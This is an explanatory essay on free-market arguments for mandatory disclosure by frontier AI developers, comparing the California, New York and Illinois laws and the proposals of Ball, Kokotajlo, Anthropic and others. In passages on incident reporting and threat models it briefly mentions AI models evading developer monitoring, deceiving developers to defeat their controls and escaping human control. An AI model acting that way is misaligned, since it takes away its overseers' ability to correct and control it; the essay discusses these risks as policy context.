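# Market-oriented arguments for mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers

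## What disclosure laws require of frontier AI developers and who is debating them

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a company to publish or report information without prescribing how it builds its product. Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have enacted such mandates for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws require the largest of these companies to explain publicly how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

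Some support for these mandates comes from free-market policy analysts, who start from a presumption against regulation. Dean W. Ball is the best known of them. Others who share that presumption oppose any mandate, while other critics think disclosure is too weak to address the danger.

### What developers know and what they publish

A frontier developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, and may use them inside the company for some time before selling them. Its staff know how those tests went and which safeguards failed. They also know about incidents, such as the theft of a model's files or a model getting around the company's monitoring. Outsiders know what the company tells them and what they can learn by using the released product.

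Developers disclose a good deal. The leading companies publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks as models improve. A new model usually comes with a system card, a report on its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Some companies also publish a model specification, which states how they intend the model to behave, including what it should refuse to do and whose instructions it should follow when two users want different things.

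Disclosure began as a voluntary practice, which a company could reduce or stop at any time. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis of a bill that year. California's legislature later took a similar view in its statutory findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but added that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

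### The economic and legal terms

Economists call such a gap in knowledge an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows much more than the others. The standard example is a used car whose seller knows that the gearbox is failing. A hospital choosing between two AI models is in a position similar to the buyer's, as is a legislator deciding whether a new rule is needed for the models.

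An externality is a cost, such as factory smoke, that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would never have had any dealings with the developer. Externalities can persist even when buyers are fully informed, because a customer who knew everything about a model might still buy it if the danger fell mainly on strangers.

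A legislature that wants to act on either problem can choose among several instruments. Under a licence, the developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A technical standard prescribes a property of the model or its development process, such as a means of shutting the model down. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and makes it pay afterwards if the model does harm. A pure disclosure mandate does none of these things, so the developer could release a risky model as long as it had told the truth about the risk.

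The three state laws go slightly beyond disclosure because they also require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The company writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first serious attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much more demanding. State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and it required their developers to set up governance programs before training began. It also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. According to CSIS, one of its most disputed clauses was a "kill switch" requirement, which called for the ability to shut a model down completely. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

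Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, as did Wiener's second bill, SB 53. For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, the bill also included a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

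New York has a similar law, which it has already rewritten once. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The new version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repeals the original text, closely follows California's law and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original amounts. Older descriptions of the RAISE Act are unreliable on several points as a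 result.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the act's main novelty as the requirement that a large developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. California had dropped its provision for an outside evaluator in 2025, and New York had removed a similar clause from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

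CSIS concludes from this history that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while bills that mirror existing industry practice have become law. That seems right, though the Illinois audit is a partial exception. The new laws therefore mostly require the most careful companies to do what they already do, and change more for a company that would have preferred to publish less.

### What the laws contain

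The three statutes share most of their definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings estimates that roughly five to eight companies fall under California's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

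| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| **Applies to** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| **Must publish** | All: basic facts about each new model. Large developers: a safety framework, and summaries of each new model's catastrophic risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted copy of the yearly audit report |
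| **Must report to government** | All: critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; same summaries; a statement of owners and contacts every two years | Incidents within 72 hours; same summaries; a statement of owners and contacts every year |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

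In December 2026, only California's law is in force. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The laws also do not cover biased hiring software, however widespread, or a fall in a company's share price.

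A safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the security of unreleased models, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company decides what its framework says about each subject. California's statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference in wording may or may not matter in practice. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

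Much of what developers must disclose goes only to officials. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Companies may also redact the documents they publish as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

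SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The same applies to a loss of control over a model. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most valuable model and no such harm followed, the developer would not have to report the theft to California as an incident under SB 53.

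New York and Illinois also require developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's ownership, offices and contact persons, and the company pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. Unlike a licence, this registration does not require an official to judge whether the model is safe.

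The Illinois audit requirement goes further than anything in the other two laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor mainly assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, and need not judge whether that framework is good.

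California and Illinois also protect employees who report serious dangers or violations. The RAISE Act has no such protection, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. The million-dollar penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

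No federal statute imposes comparable duties as of December 2026, although members of Congress have proposed several. President Donald Trump's administration has mostly opposed the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt them by passing a federal law that would displace them. Meanwhile, the state laws have effects well beyond those states' borders. State lawmakers cited in Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, and a developer has little reason to write a separate safety framework for the rest of the country.

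### The participants and their interests

Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and then served as a senior policy adviser on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Since July 2026 he has worked for OpenAI, where, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he leads a new team on the company's frontier policy and internal governance. These laws regulate OpenAI, so anything Ball has written on disclosure since then comes from an interested party. But he had already argued for disclosure in a 2024 article with Daniel Kokotajlo.

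Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, has since warned that AI developers may lose control of their systems. He does not share Ball's general suspicion of regulation, which is partly why their agreement was notable.

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and has argued for more than a decade that innovators should not need permission in advance. John Bailey writes on AI policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. The institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws at length.

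The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, many of them start-ups, and profits when they grow. It therefore has a financial interest in any duties that a young company would take on when it crossed the thresholds for computing power and revenue. Frontier developers also have interests at stake, not all of which favour fewer rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drafted a transparency framework in 2025 and offered it to legislators as a model for laws that would bind only the largest developers, including Anthropic.

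## Joint proposals by AI safety advocates and free-market analysts

Anthropic's July 2025 framework was one of several disclosure proposals that preceded the state laws. Two people who had taken opposite sides on SB 1047 made another before that framework.

### How opponents over SB 1047 came to write together

Daniel Kokotajlo supported SB 1047, and Dean Ball was among its critics. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasts and plans for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He left because he had lost hope that the company would handle such a system responsibly. He refused to sign exit papers that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, even though this put his shares at risk. After the press reported the story, OpenAI changed its exit terms and let him keep the shares.

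Ball had a much better opinion of OpenAI, but he took Kokotajlo's forecasts seriously. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026, and Ball found the part about 2024 accurate in many details. In a joint podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he said this record made it hard to dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe.

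Both also feared that AI would concentrate power. Ball worried that a few agencies and companies would have superhuman AI while everyone else went without. Kokotajlo thought that whoever controlled the largest data centres might command AI systems more obedient than any dictator's army. This fear does not require believing that AI will escape human control, so they could share it while disagreeing about the danger from AI itself.

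Within weeks of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in Time. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed that the public could not deliberate about AI policy while even many experts did not know what AI companies were building. Each of their four measures could be a law or a voluntary commitment, so the article did not call for a mandate. Kokotajlo went further in an interview, saying that if the government mandated only one thing, it should be this package.

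### The four measures

The most novel measure concerned capabilities still in development. A developer would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety framework. It would reveal only that the model had the capability and could keep the method secret. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could instead make the announcement without naming the company. Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorts its models into numbered safety levels. If a new model moved from level 2 to level 3, the public would hear about it. The scheme therefore depends on every developer having a published framework.

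Ball wanted this because so many disagreements about AI policy, even among well-informed people, come down to what is happening inside the companies. Kokotajlo was more concerned with timing. He expected some of the riskiest decisions to come when a company used a powerful model for its own research, possibly well before any customer had access to it. A disclosure rule that applied only at release could miss those decisions.

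The second measure was to publish the model specification or a similar document, though the company could keep its training methods secret. Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons. Users could tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, and researchers could collect examples of unintended behaviour. Outside readers would notice mistakes in the document sooner, much as they find flaws in open-source code. Most importantly, people had a democratic right to know what goals AI systems were learning to pursue, once those systems were used throughout the economy and government.

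Kokotajlo worried about hidden instructions. He recalled that Google's Gemini had instructions to make pictures racially diverse whether or not the user wanted that. He found such episodes merely silly in current products, but thought that if everyone relied on an AGI whose real instructions only a few people at one company knew, those people would have enormous power. Ball also saw a commercial use for the document, and hoped that people might one day adjust a model's specification to their liking, within limits.

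Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted developers to publish safety cases, which are written arguments for why a particular system is safe enough. The term comes from other industries, where the standard of proof can be strict. They proposed a looser standard, under which a developer would explain how a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it will not cause a catastrophe. The developer could redact sensitive intellectual property. Scientists and the public would read the document and respond to it, but no regulator would have to approve it.

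Ball and Kokotajlo had slightly different ideas of a safety case. Ball thought it would show that a specific model was consistent with the company's general safety framework, while Kokotajlo wanted it to answer the particular fears that other people had raised. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kokotajlo said a single paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, because the model was too limited to take over anything. He expected that as models improved, the public would ask harder questions, the company's press office would pass them to its researchers, and the answers would grow to many pages. He had heard such arguments in the OpenAI cafeteria and thought academics should be able to join them.

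This mechanism appeals to Ball largely because it needs no bureaucracy. It works only if the public keeps asking questions and the company fears looking evasive. Some critics accused Kokotajlo of "safety washing" for giving such an undemanding document that name. Their criticism has some merit, since a company could satisfy the requirement with a poor argument.

The last measure would protect employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law. Ball and Kokotajlo started from the final text of SB 1047, even though Ball had opposed the bill. He called the protection essential because a system without government audits has few other ways to catch a company that breaks its own framework. Kokotajlo wanted an anonymous hotline to a government body with technical expertise, so that a worried researcher could ask whether a decision was as dangerous as it looked. Both wanted employees to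 take their evidence to the government privately, because proving a claim would often mean revealing trade secrets.

### What Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about

In the interview, the two differed most on who should make decisions once the public was informed. Ball wanted companies largely to govern themselves for the next few years. He doubted anyone could write good rules for such an unpredictable transition, but he thought better information would improve the incentives of companies, employees and officials. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take some decisions away from the companies, and saw disclosure as preparation for that.

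They also disagreed about how far to trust the companies. Ball considered the leading developers fairly responsible, given how fast they had grown. Kokotajlo argued that a company racing its rivals will persuade itself that its plans are safe, even if its staff are sincere.

The technical question behind this was whether developers can make AI safe by trial and error. Ball suspected that they could. Kokotajlo compared the problem to spaceflight. SpaceX can let an uncrewed test rocket explode and learn from the wreck, but it has to work differently when people are on board, and he thought AI developers would reach the equivalent stage at around the level of AGI. Ball was not sure that Kokotajlo was wrong. He conceded that companies have a commercial reason to treat safety as a trial-and-error problem whether or not it is one, and that only they could investigate the question properly. This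 concession gives even an optimist about the companies a reason to want disclosure.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked why outsiders should not inspect the training process directly. Kokotajlo agreed that they should. Ball accepted the need for a check but wanted private institutions to provide it, much as merchants had developed marine insurance to deal with lost cargo. He mentioned METR, a private group that tests AI models, as an early example. He predicted that government inspectors would police offensive language and neglect the serious dangers. Kokotajlo shared Ball's low opinion of the government's record and said he favoured public oversight only for lack of a better option. The Illinois audit falls somewhere between their positions because it is private but compulsory.

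### Regulating the company instead of the model

A disclosure law also has to define whom it covers. Before Ball joined the White House, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a frontier AI law should apply to companies with certain characteristics and give less weight to particular models or uses.

They mainly criticized SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A training threshold does not count that computing power. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models will exceed the threshold.

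Training operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computing power it used to generate artificial training data. If a large model designs a more efficient successor that needs little computing power, should the law cover the successor too? Two states could adopt the same threshold but cover different models because they answer these questions differently.

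A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that this would give developers a reason not to look for such properties. The same objection applies to the first measure in the Time article, although they did not make the connection. A company that must announce a capability when it first observes it can avoid the announcement by testing less or defining its thresholds loosely.

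Some risks do not come from any single model, so a rule about individual large models would not cover them. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together might do what none of them could do alone.

The paper also objected to rules about how AI is used. It argued that a user can hardly detect a tendency to deceive that arose during training, and may be the one deceived. Such rules can also burden many more people. The paper's example was HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that, on a plain reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the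 advertisement.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. For a free-market analyst, the advantages of a spending trigger are that it exempts start-ups and that legislators can follow a handful of company budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

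Companies might try to evade the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They had a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. They argued that rules for the leading companies would still be necessary in that case, but admitted that they had no very good proposal for everyone else.

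The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto took a different view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against general thresholds based on company size. Such thresholds could miss a small company with a very influential model, such as China's DeepSeek, and could cover a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed in its comments on the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable for now. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them as the best available way to limit the burden of regulation, a reason that should appeal to free-market analysts.

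The two positions are closer than they look. A threshold based on AI research spending would not cover a carmaker with a small AI team, so it avoids half of the California group's objection. The other half still applies, because a frugal developer could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion a year. But Bommasani and colleagues did not trust training compute alone either, and recommended using it at most as a first filter.

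### Proposals from Anthropic and from academics

Anthropic released its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on the day the Carnegie Endowment published Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The proposal would cover developers with annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or with research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. Each developer would publish a safety framework and certify its compliance. It would also publish a system card when it released a model and update the card after any substantial revision. Companies could redact information whose release would endanger the public or the model's security.

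Anthropic also wanted the law to forbid developers from lying about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. This solves a problem that Bommasani and colleagues had noticed in whistleblower law. Many protections apply only to employees who report something illegal, and a company that ignores its own safety framework may not be breaking any law. If lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who reports the lie can rely on existing protections.

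Anthropic is a developer with a strong public commitment to safety, but much of its reasoning resembles Ball's. It argued that rigid government standards would do harm because methods for testing models go out of date within months, and that disclosure could show policymakers whether they needed to do more. It also had a competitive interest, since it already published most of what it proposed to require and other companies were less consistent. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A legal requirement would stop rivals, and Anthropic itself in the future, from quietly abandoning disclosure.

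The California group favored much broader disclosure, although it endorsed no particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to reveal more about how they obtain training data, guard against risks, secure their models and test them before release, and about how customers use the models afterwards. They relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosure about risk mitigations and 15 percent for disclosure about the effects of their models in use.

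They also doubted that a developer's own disclosures would be enough, since a company can reveal only what it knows. Independent researchers can find dangers that the company's staff have missed, but many developers' terms of service forbid the necessary tests. The group therefore favoured legal protection for good-faith safety research. It also proposed a reporting system for harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The definition of a reportable event would be narrow at first, so that serious cases would not be overlooked among trivial ones. The group adopted the motto "trust but verify" for this programme, which was more demanding than Anthropic's.

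### Which measures reached state law

The legislatures took most from the proposals that dealt with frameworks, releases and incidents.

| Proposed measure | Who proposed it | Result in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice when a model in development reaches a major capability | Ball and Kokotajlo | Not adopted; officials receive summaries of risks from internal use |
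| Published model specification | Ball and Kokotajlo | Not adopted |
| Published safety case | Ball and Kokotajlo | Partly adopted, as summaries of risk assessments for new models |
| Published safety framework | Anthropic | Adopted in all three |
| Whistleblower protection | Ball and Kokotajlo; Bommasani and colleagues | Adopted in California and Illinois |
| Incident reports to government | Bommasani and colleagues | Adopted in all three |
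| Independent checks | Bommasani and colleagues | Adopted in Illinois, as a yearly audit of compliance |
| Coverage based on AI spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan; Anthropic, as an alternative to revenue | Not adopted; the laws combine training compute with revenue |

The largest loss is in the first row. Suppose a developer finds in January that an unfinished model can give expert help with a biological weapon, then releases the model in June with safeguards. Under the Time proposal, the public would learn this in January. Under the state laws, officials might learn it in the spring from a confidential summary of risks from internal use, and the public would learn it in June. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that people deserved the earlier notice to have more time to prepare.

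Companies have sometimes given such notice voluntarily. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic warned in February 2025 that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, then released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards in May. The warning revealed nothing about how Anthropic had trained the model, which suggests that companies can give early notice without exposing trade secrets.

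Ball and Ramakrishnan had meanwhile sketched a version that would be harder to evade. A developer might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and what tests it had run to find them. It would also have to disclose if it had stopped testing. They offered this only as an illustration and did not specify whether the reports would go to the public or the government.

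It is harder to explain why the laws do not require developers to publish a model specification. The laws generally followed existing industry practice, and by 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic had published such documents. A requirement to keep them public would have been a small burden for those two companies.

Each side made concessions to reach these agreements. At least in the joint proposal, Kokotajlo set aside the legal duty of care that SB 1047 would have imposed and any power for officials to reject a company's safety case. Ball accepted that the law could require companies to publish, and took the whistleblower clause from a bill he had opposed. Anthropic offered to give up its freedom to stop publishing, a small concession because it meant to continue. But Ball and Kokotajlo expected different results from disclosure. Kokotajlo thought an informed public would be better able to adopt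 stronger rules, while Ball hoped better information would allow companies to govern themselves for some years without such rules.

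## The argument that government must see before it can regulate

Ball and Kokotajlo could recommend the same disclosures because both thought outsiders knew too little to decide what should come next. Other writers have built on that premise, arguing that when a government cannot tell whether a strict rule would help, its first rule should produce knowledge.

### How the argument runs

Ball made an early version of this argument in late 2024 in *Here's What I Think We Should Do*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that nobody yet knew enough about catastrophic risk to justify top-down controls on AI models. He thought the main problems were scientific, and that progress depended on measuring what models can do. For example, a law against irresponsible use of AI would hardly help a doctor judge whether using a model for diagnosis would risk a malpractice suit, but a good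 test of the model's diagnoses would.

Ball therefore wanted the federal government to require basic transparency first. Frontier developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and model specifications and honor the commitments in them, and employees could report violations to a federal agency. No official would approve the documents "unless and until the need is demonstrated". Ball also wanted to keep the Biden administration's reporting requirements for frontier developers, although he hoped to undo much of its other AI policy.

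The most complete version of the argument is *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter, who directs LawAI, and Charlie Bullock. The paper assumes that AI may, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what abilities such systems will have or how best to manage them. It also assumes that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to become competent at providing it. The paper does not defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

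At first, only a few companies have the relevant knowledge, and even they may not know right away what a new model can do. Winter and Bullock point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

A government that acts on too little knowledge may write a bad rule. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have aged almost as badly. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was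 locking in a bad arrangement and so bringing about the world people wanted to avoid.

Failing to write a needed rule can also do harm. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably did great harm, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But hardly anyone concludes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, they argue, governments will intervene at some point, and will probably do so clumsily if they are ignorant about it.

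A possible example came on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that two of its models were now under export controls. The company had to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using them, as Mark Dalton recounts in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026). The move was abrupt, but Anthropic already published more about its models than some rivals did, so a lack of published documents is unlikely to fully explain it.

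If both mistakes are harmful and information is easy to collect, it makes sense for government to collect the information first. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. But they would also have governments spend almost without limit on expertise and preparation. A free-market analyst could accept the reporting rule and still object to this spending.

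Winter and Bullock also distinguish publication from confidential reporting. Publication lets academics, civil society groups and rival companies examine what a developer says, while a confidential report can include details that would help a thief or a competitor. They want the federal government to receive the confidential reports because most states lack the staff to protect and use them. Existing state laws only partly fit this advice, since incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to state officials under those laws.

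People with quite different views of regulation agree that the first step is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory group included Ball, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about delay. They warn that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for better evidence to put off regulation, and conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

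John Bailey, in his report for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This differs a little from Ball's point about ignorance, since even officials who understood today's models perfectly would have trouble writing a detailed rule that suited next year's.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when it is better to learn about a risk before regulating it. Suppose a legislature is considering a strict AI safety rule and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk from AI is high. The rule produces a net benefit of 100 if the risk is high and a net loss of 40, from lost innovation, if the risk is low. Doing nothing counts as 0.

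Adopting the rule without more information has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 = −12, so the legislature does better by doing nothing.

Now suppose a disclosure law produces a signal of whether the risk is high or low, and the signal is right 80 percent of the time in either case. The legislature adopts the rule only if the signal points to high risk. There is a 16 percent chance that it adopts a rule it needs (0.2 × 0.8) and a 16 percent chance that it adopts one it does not need (0.8 × 0.2). The expected result is 0.16 × 100 − 0.16 × 40 = 9.6, which is also the most the disclosure law could cost and still be worth having.

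A signal that is right 60 percent of the time adds nothing. If the legislature followed it, the expected result would be 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 40 = −0.8, so it does better to do nothing, as it would have done without the signal.

| How often the signal is right | Chance of adopting a needed rule | Chance of adopting an unneeded rule | Expected result of following the signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
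| 60% | 12% | 32% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

With these numbers, the signal has value only if it is right more than about 61.5 percent of the time. Below that threshold, legislators could learn something true about AI from a disclosure law, but it would have no value for this decision because they would choose the same policy without it.

Even an accurate signal is worthless if nobody would act on it. Similarly, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economics study of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot project as valuable only because it changes what the firm can do when it later decides whether to deploy the technology. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation warns that SB 53's quarterly risk summaries may become a formality that obscures the real risks with paperwork if California's emergency services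 office does not analyse them and use what it learns.

This condition is awkward for Ball. In the 2024 essay he said that too little was known to impose top-down controls, but also that he was more confident than ever that such controls would not work. If he is right that they would not work, no disclosure should persuade a legislature to adopt them, so disclosure has to be useful for other decisions. Ball had some in mind, for example that independent evaluators could build better tests and that officials might one day need to approve safety frameworks after all. But a legislator who backs disclosure to find out whether strict controls are necessary has a different reason from his.

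The example also assumes that a bad rule is hard to repeal. Suppose legislators could repeal it so quickly that the loss was only 4 instead of 40. Adopting the rule immediately would then have an expected result of 16.8, which is better than waiting for the 80 percent signal. Someone who trusts legislatures to correct their mistakes therefore has less reason to insist that government see before it regulates.

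### The values built into models

People outside government can also act on disclosures. In *AI Transparency*, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue separately that the public should know what values companies build into their models. They wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. They mention weapons and cyberattacks, but they care at least as much about political bias and children's safety.

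Like Kokotajlo, they cite Gemini's racially diverse pictures, which included black women as Founding Fathers. They argue that people noticed only because the pictures contradicted familiar history, and that a slant in answers about current politics would be much harder to spot. They also cite a study that gave 24 language models 11 political orientation tests and found that 23 leaned left. The exception was a model trained to lean right.

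The study does not establish why the models leaned left. Burtell and Mahmood suggest possible causes, including biased training text, the people who rate a model's answers, and hidden instructions from the developer. Their evidence that executives introduce bias on purpose is thin. When someone suggested online that OpenAI should steer its model towards "better policies", its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked him for the "feature request" and promised to do it, but he may well have been joking. A published specification would help show whether a company intended such a slant.

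Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering each model's training objectives, intended values and changes made after initial training. Developers would also publish safety plans, test results and information about serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The government would not choose the models' values. Consumers could switch to another model, and people harmed by a model could compare its developer's precautions with those of other companies in court.

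Proponents' best evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal document, more than 200 pages long, that explicitly allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them, without a new law requiring it to. If Meta had been required to publish the document from the start, it might never have written the passages, although it might also have written something vaguer.

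This argument would still apply if officials knew everything they needed to know about catastrophic risk. But it works only if people have different models to choose from. A conservative who learns that a model leans left gains little by switching if nearly every other model leans the same way, unless companies start to compete for customers like him.

### The cost of waiting

By some measures, AI capabilities now double within months, while disclosure laws take much longer to produce any disclosures. In Illinois, the law's safety framework duties start almost 18 months after its signing. A capability that doubled every four months would grow more than twentyfold in that time.

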